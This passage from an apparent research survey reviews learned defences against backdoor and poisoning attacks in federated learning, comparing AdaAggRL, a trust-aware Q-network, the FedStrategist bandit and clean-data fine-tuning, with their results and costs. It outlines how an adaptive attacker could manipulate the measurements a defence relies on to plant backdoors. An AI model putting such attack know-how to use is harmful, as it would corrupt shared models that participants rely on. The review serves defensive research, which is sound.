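AdaAggRL also needs clients to return. In the experiments, each client takes part about once every ten rounds. A phone that takes part once in a whole job has no history to compare, so the defence is better suited to a consortium.

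### Q-networks and bandits

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) treats each client's honesty as a hidden state. The server tracks this state with Bayes' rule, using the direction and length of each update and how the update changes accuracy on a small validation set. It uses a deep Q-network, which predicts the return of each available action, to choose whether to raise, lower or keep the trust scores that weight the clients in the average.

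The results are weak even against a fixed backdoor attack. With ten CIFAR-10 clients, five per round, backdoor success rose from about 1% in the first round to 43% in round 50. By then the server was no better than chance at telling malicious clients from honest ones. Palit compares the network with three other controllers, but the models trained with those barely worked, reaching about 16% accuracy. The paper reports no test against an attacker that learns in response.

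*FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) uses a contextual bandit to choose between FedAvg, the median and Krum each round. The bandit learns which choice gives the highest reward in a given situation but does not plan for later rounds. It bases its choice on the spread of the updates' lengths, how well their directions agree, and the length of the average update. The reward is the gain in accuracy minus a penalty for the chosen rule, weighted by $\lambda$.

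With 20 clients, five of them malicious, the bandit reached 28.73% accuracy on very uneven CIFAR-10 data, slightly above the median's 27.38%. Under a "stealth" attack that gives malicious updates an average length, it reached 38.82%, compared with 39.43% for plain FedAvg. The bandit chose FedAvg in 92–94% of rounds under this attack, although Haque and colleagues describe its policy there as conservative.

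They also say that raising $\lambda$ makes the server more cautious. The formula implies the opposite, because the robust rules have higher costs. In the experiment, $\lambda$ made almost no difference.

Both attacks in the study are fixed. A learning attacker could try to control the three measurements so that the bandit picks the rule that suits the attack. Haque and colleagues propose testing attackers that manipulate several of the measurements at once.

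### Leaving the attacker less to find

A defence can also leave less for a policy to discover. Fenaux and colleagues classify backdoor attacks by $\delta$, the expected distance between malicious and honest updates. Outlier filters and robust rules stop attacks with $\delta$ above some level $\delta_1$. Fine-tuning the global model on clean data removes weakly planted backdoors, those with $\delta$ below some level $\delta_2$. A server that does both is vulnerable only when

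$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

A learned attack can be seen as a search for this gap, which does not exist if $\delta_1$ is less than $\delta_2$. The experiments support the conjecture that $\delta_1$ can be less than $\delta_2$.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that a defence that withstands their fully informed attackers will withstand any weaker one. This is true if the attackers make the best possible use of their information, but the researchers designed the attacks by hand. A learned policy with less information could find an attack the researchers missed, especially if it plans over many rounds. Training a policy with the same full information would be a stronger test.

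### Defences against POLAR

So far, only Yu and colleagues appear to have tested defences against POLAR, and they tried six. Because POLAR's rewards are local scores, hiding or varying the aggregation rule would not directly affect its search, though varying the rule could change how often the server accepts its updates.

Fine-tuning on clean data is a promising defence against POLAR, because POLAR keeps its deviation small by changing only a few layers. AdaAggRL is less promising, because it was tested only on the global model's accuracy, not on backdoor success, and because most layers of a POLAR update come from honest training.

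The closest evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who tested MARS against 3DFed, but 3DFed follows a fixed procedure and hides its backdoor differently.

### What the server has to pay

The meta-Stackelberg defence needs the most preparation. The server runs 100 iterations with ten simulated attacks in each. Each simulated run lasts 200 rounds for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, so the server simulates at least 200,000 and 500,000 rounds respectively. Li, Sun and Zheng's attackers needed 80,000 against Krum. Li and colleagues give no run time for the defence, but they used the same model of GPU, a P100, as the 2022 experiments, where each simulated round took 0.36 to 0.72 seconds. At that speed, the MNIST simulations would take about 20 to 40 hours. The server can run them before the job starts, and it knows the model and schedule in advance, which attackers may not.

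Preparation also depends on how much clean data is available and how evenly it covers the classes. Under the IPM attack on MNIST, average accuracy fell from 89.51% with 100 clean examples to 85.47% with 60 and 69.02% with 20, where two digits were missing. When 70% of the 100 examples came from one class, accuracy was 75.72%. Fenaux and colleagues' fine-tuning can need more data. One CIFAR-10 setting uses 2,000 images, slightly fewer than an average client holds. A company might get such data from volunteers who accept looser privacy terms, but a group of hospitals may find it harder to collect a shared sample.

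AdaAggRL needs no clean reference set to score updates, but it adds computation to every round. Wang and colleagues report that its CIFAR-10 rounds take 50% longer than the average for the other five rules, which include an unusually slow Krum. With ten clients, a round takes 7.2 seconds, about twice the 3.5 seconds for the median. The extra time grows with the number of clients, so at this rate a round with 1,000 clients would take about six minutes longer on one GPU. These times do not include training the policy.

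The learned defences also reduce privacy, because each of them examines individual updates that secure aggregation would hide. All three of the Q-network's signals require the server to see each client's update, although Palit presents the network as suitable for secure aggregation. AdaAggRL also reconstructs data from every client. Wang and colleagues stop the reconstruction after 30 steps, when the images are still unrecognisable. Continuing to 50 steps would have raised accuracy under LMP only from 96.36% to 96.64%, but clients still have to trust the server to stop at 30.
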